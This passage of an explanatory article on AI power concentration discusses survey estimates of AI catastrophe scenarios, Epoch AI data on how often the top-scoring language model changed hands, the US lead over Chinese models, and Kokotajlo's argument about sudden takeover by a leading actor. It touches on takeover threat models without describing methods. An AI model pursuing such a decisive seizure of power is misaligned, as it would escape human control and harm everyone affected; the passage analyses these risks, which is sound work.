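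Respondents gave each scenario a probability on the assumption that an AI-related catastrophe occurs, so their answers aren't estimates of how likely a catastrophe is. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*, the median respondent put the chance of a catastrophe at about 10%. Someone who gave that figure and assigned a scenario 12% would put its overall probability at a little over 1%. The article also notes that the respondents had made careers of the subject because they thought AI might be dangerous, so they were more worried than AI experts in general.

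### Who has been in the lead

More recent data partly test whether faster progress leaves fewer leaders. The research organisation Epoch AI combines the results of many tests of language models into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and in 2026 it counted how often the top-scoring model had changed. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, GPT-4 led for about a year, until Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. Since then the top model had changed 17 times, and the median lead had lasted about seven weeks. OpenAI's o1 had the longest lead after GPT-4's, at just over three months.

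Progress sped up over roughly the same period. Epoch AI estimates that the best score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and by about 15 points a year afterwards. Faster progress coincided with shorter leads, the opposite of what one would expect from the sudden-takeover package.

Faster progress explains part of why leads became shorter. A model that is 6 points ahead of its rivals keeps its lead for nine months if they gain 8 points a year, but for less than five months, roughly half as long, if they gain 15. Leads actually fell more than sevenfold, from a year to a median of seven weeks, so it seems likely that more developers were also working close to the frontier. This comparison exaggerates the change somewhat, because the year was a single, unusually long lead.

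However, the count is of models, while polarity concerns actors. A company can replace its own leading model with a better version without losing any power, so the 17 changes can't simply be read as 17 transfers from one company to another. Some changes do involve different companies. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 overtook Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on another index, from the firm Artificial Analysis.

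Although several companies compete closely, one country has consistently led. Epoch AI found that every model at the frontier since 2023 came from the United States, and that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have been closer behind, trailing the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026, according to Epoch AI. That lag gives a rough idea of how long a new level of ability takes to become widely available.

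A seven-month lead is not decisive at the present pace. By Kokotajlo's original reckoning, it would equal thirty years of progress during the Industrial Revolution if the world were now changing about 51 times as fast. But by his correction, the gap would shrink as everyone sped up unless the leader kept adding to its secrets. We can't tell from the recent record which would happen, because AI hasn't yet accelerated the world economy nearly that much.

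The index also can't track a company that keeps its models secret, because outsiders can't test them. It doesn't measure who owns the data centres, who commands the armed forces, or who could order a company to hand over its models. If a government nationalised its leading AI companies, as Kokotajlo imagined, several powerful actors could become one without any change in the scores.
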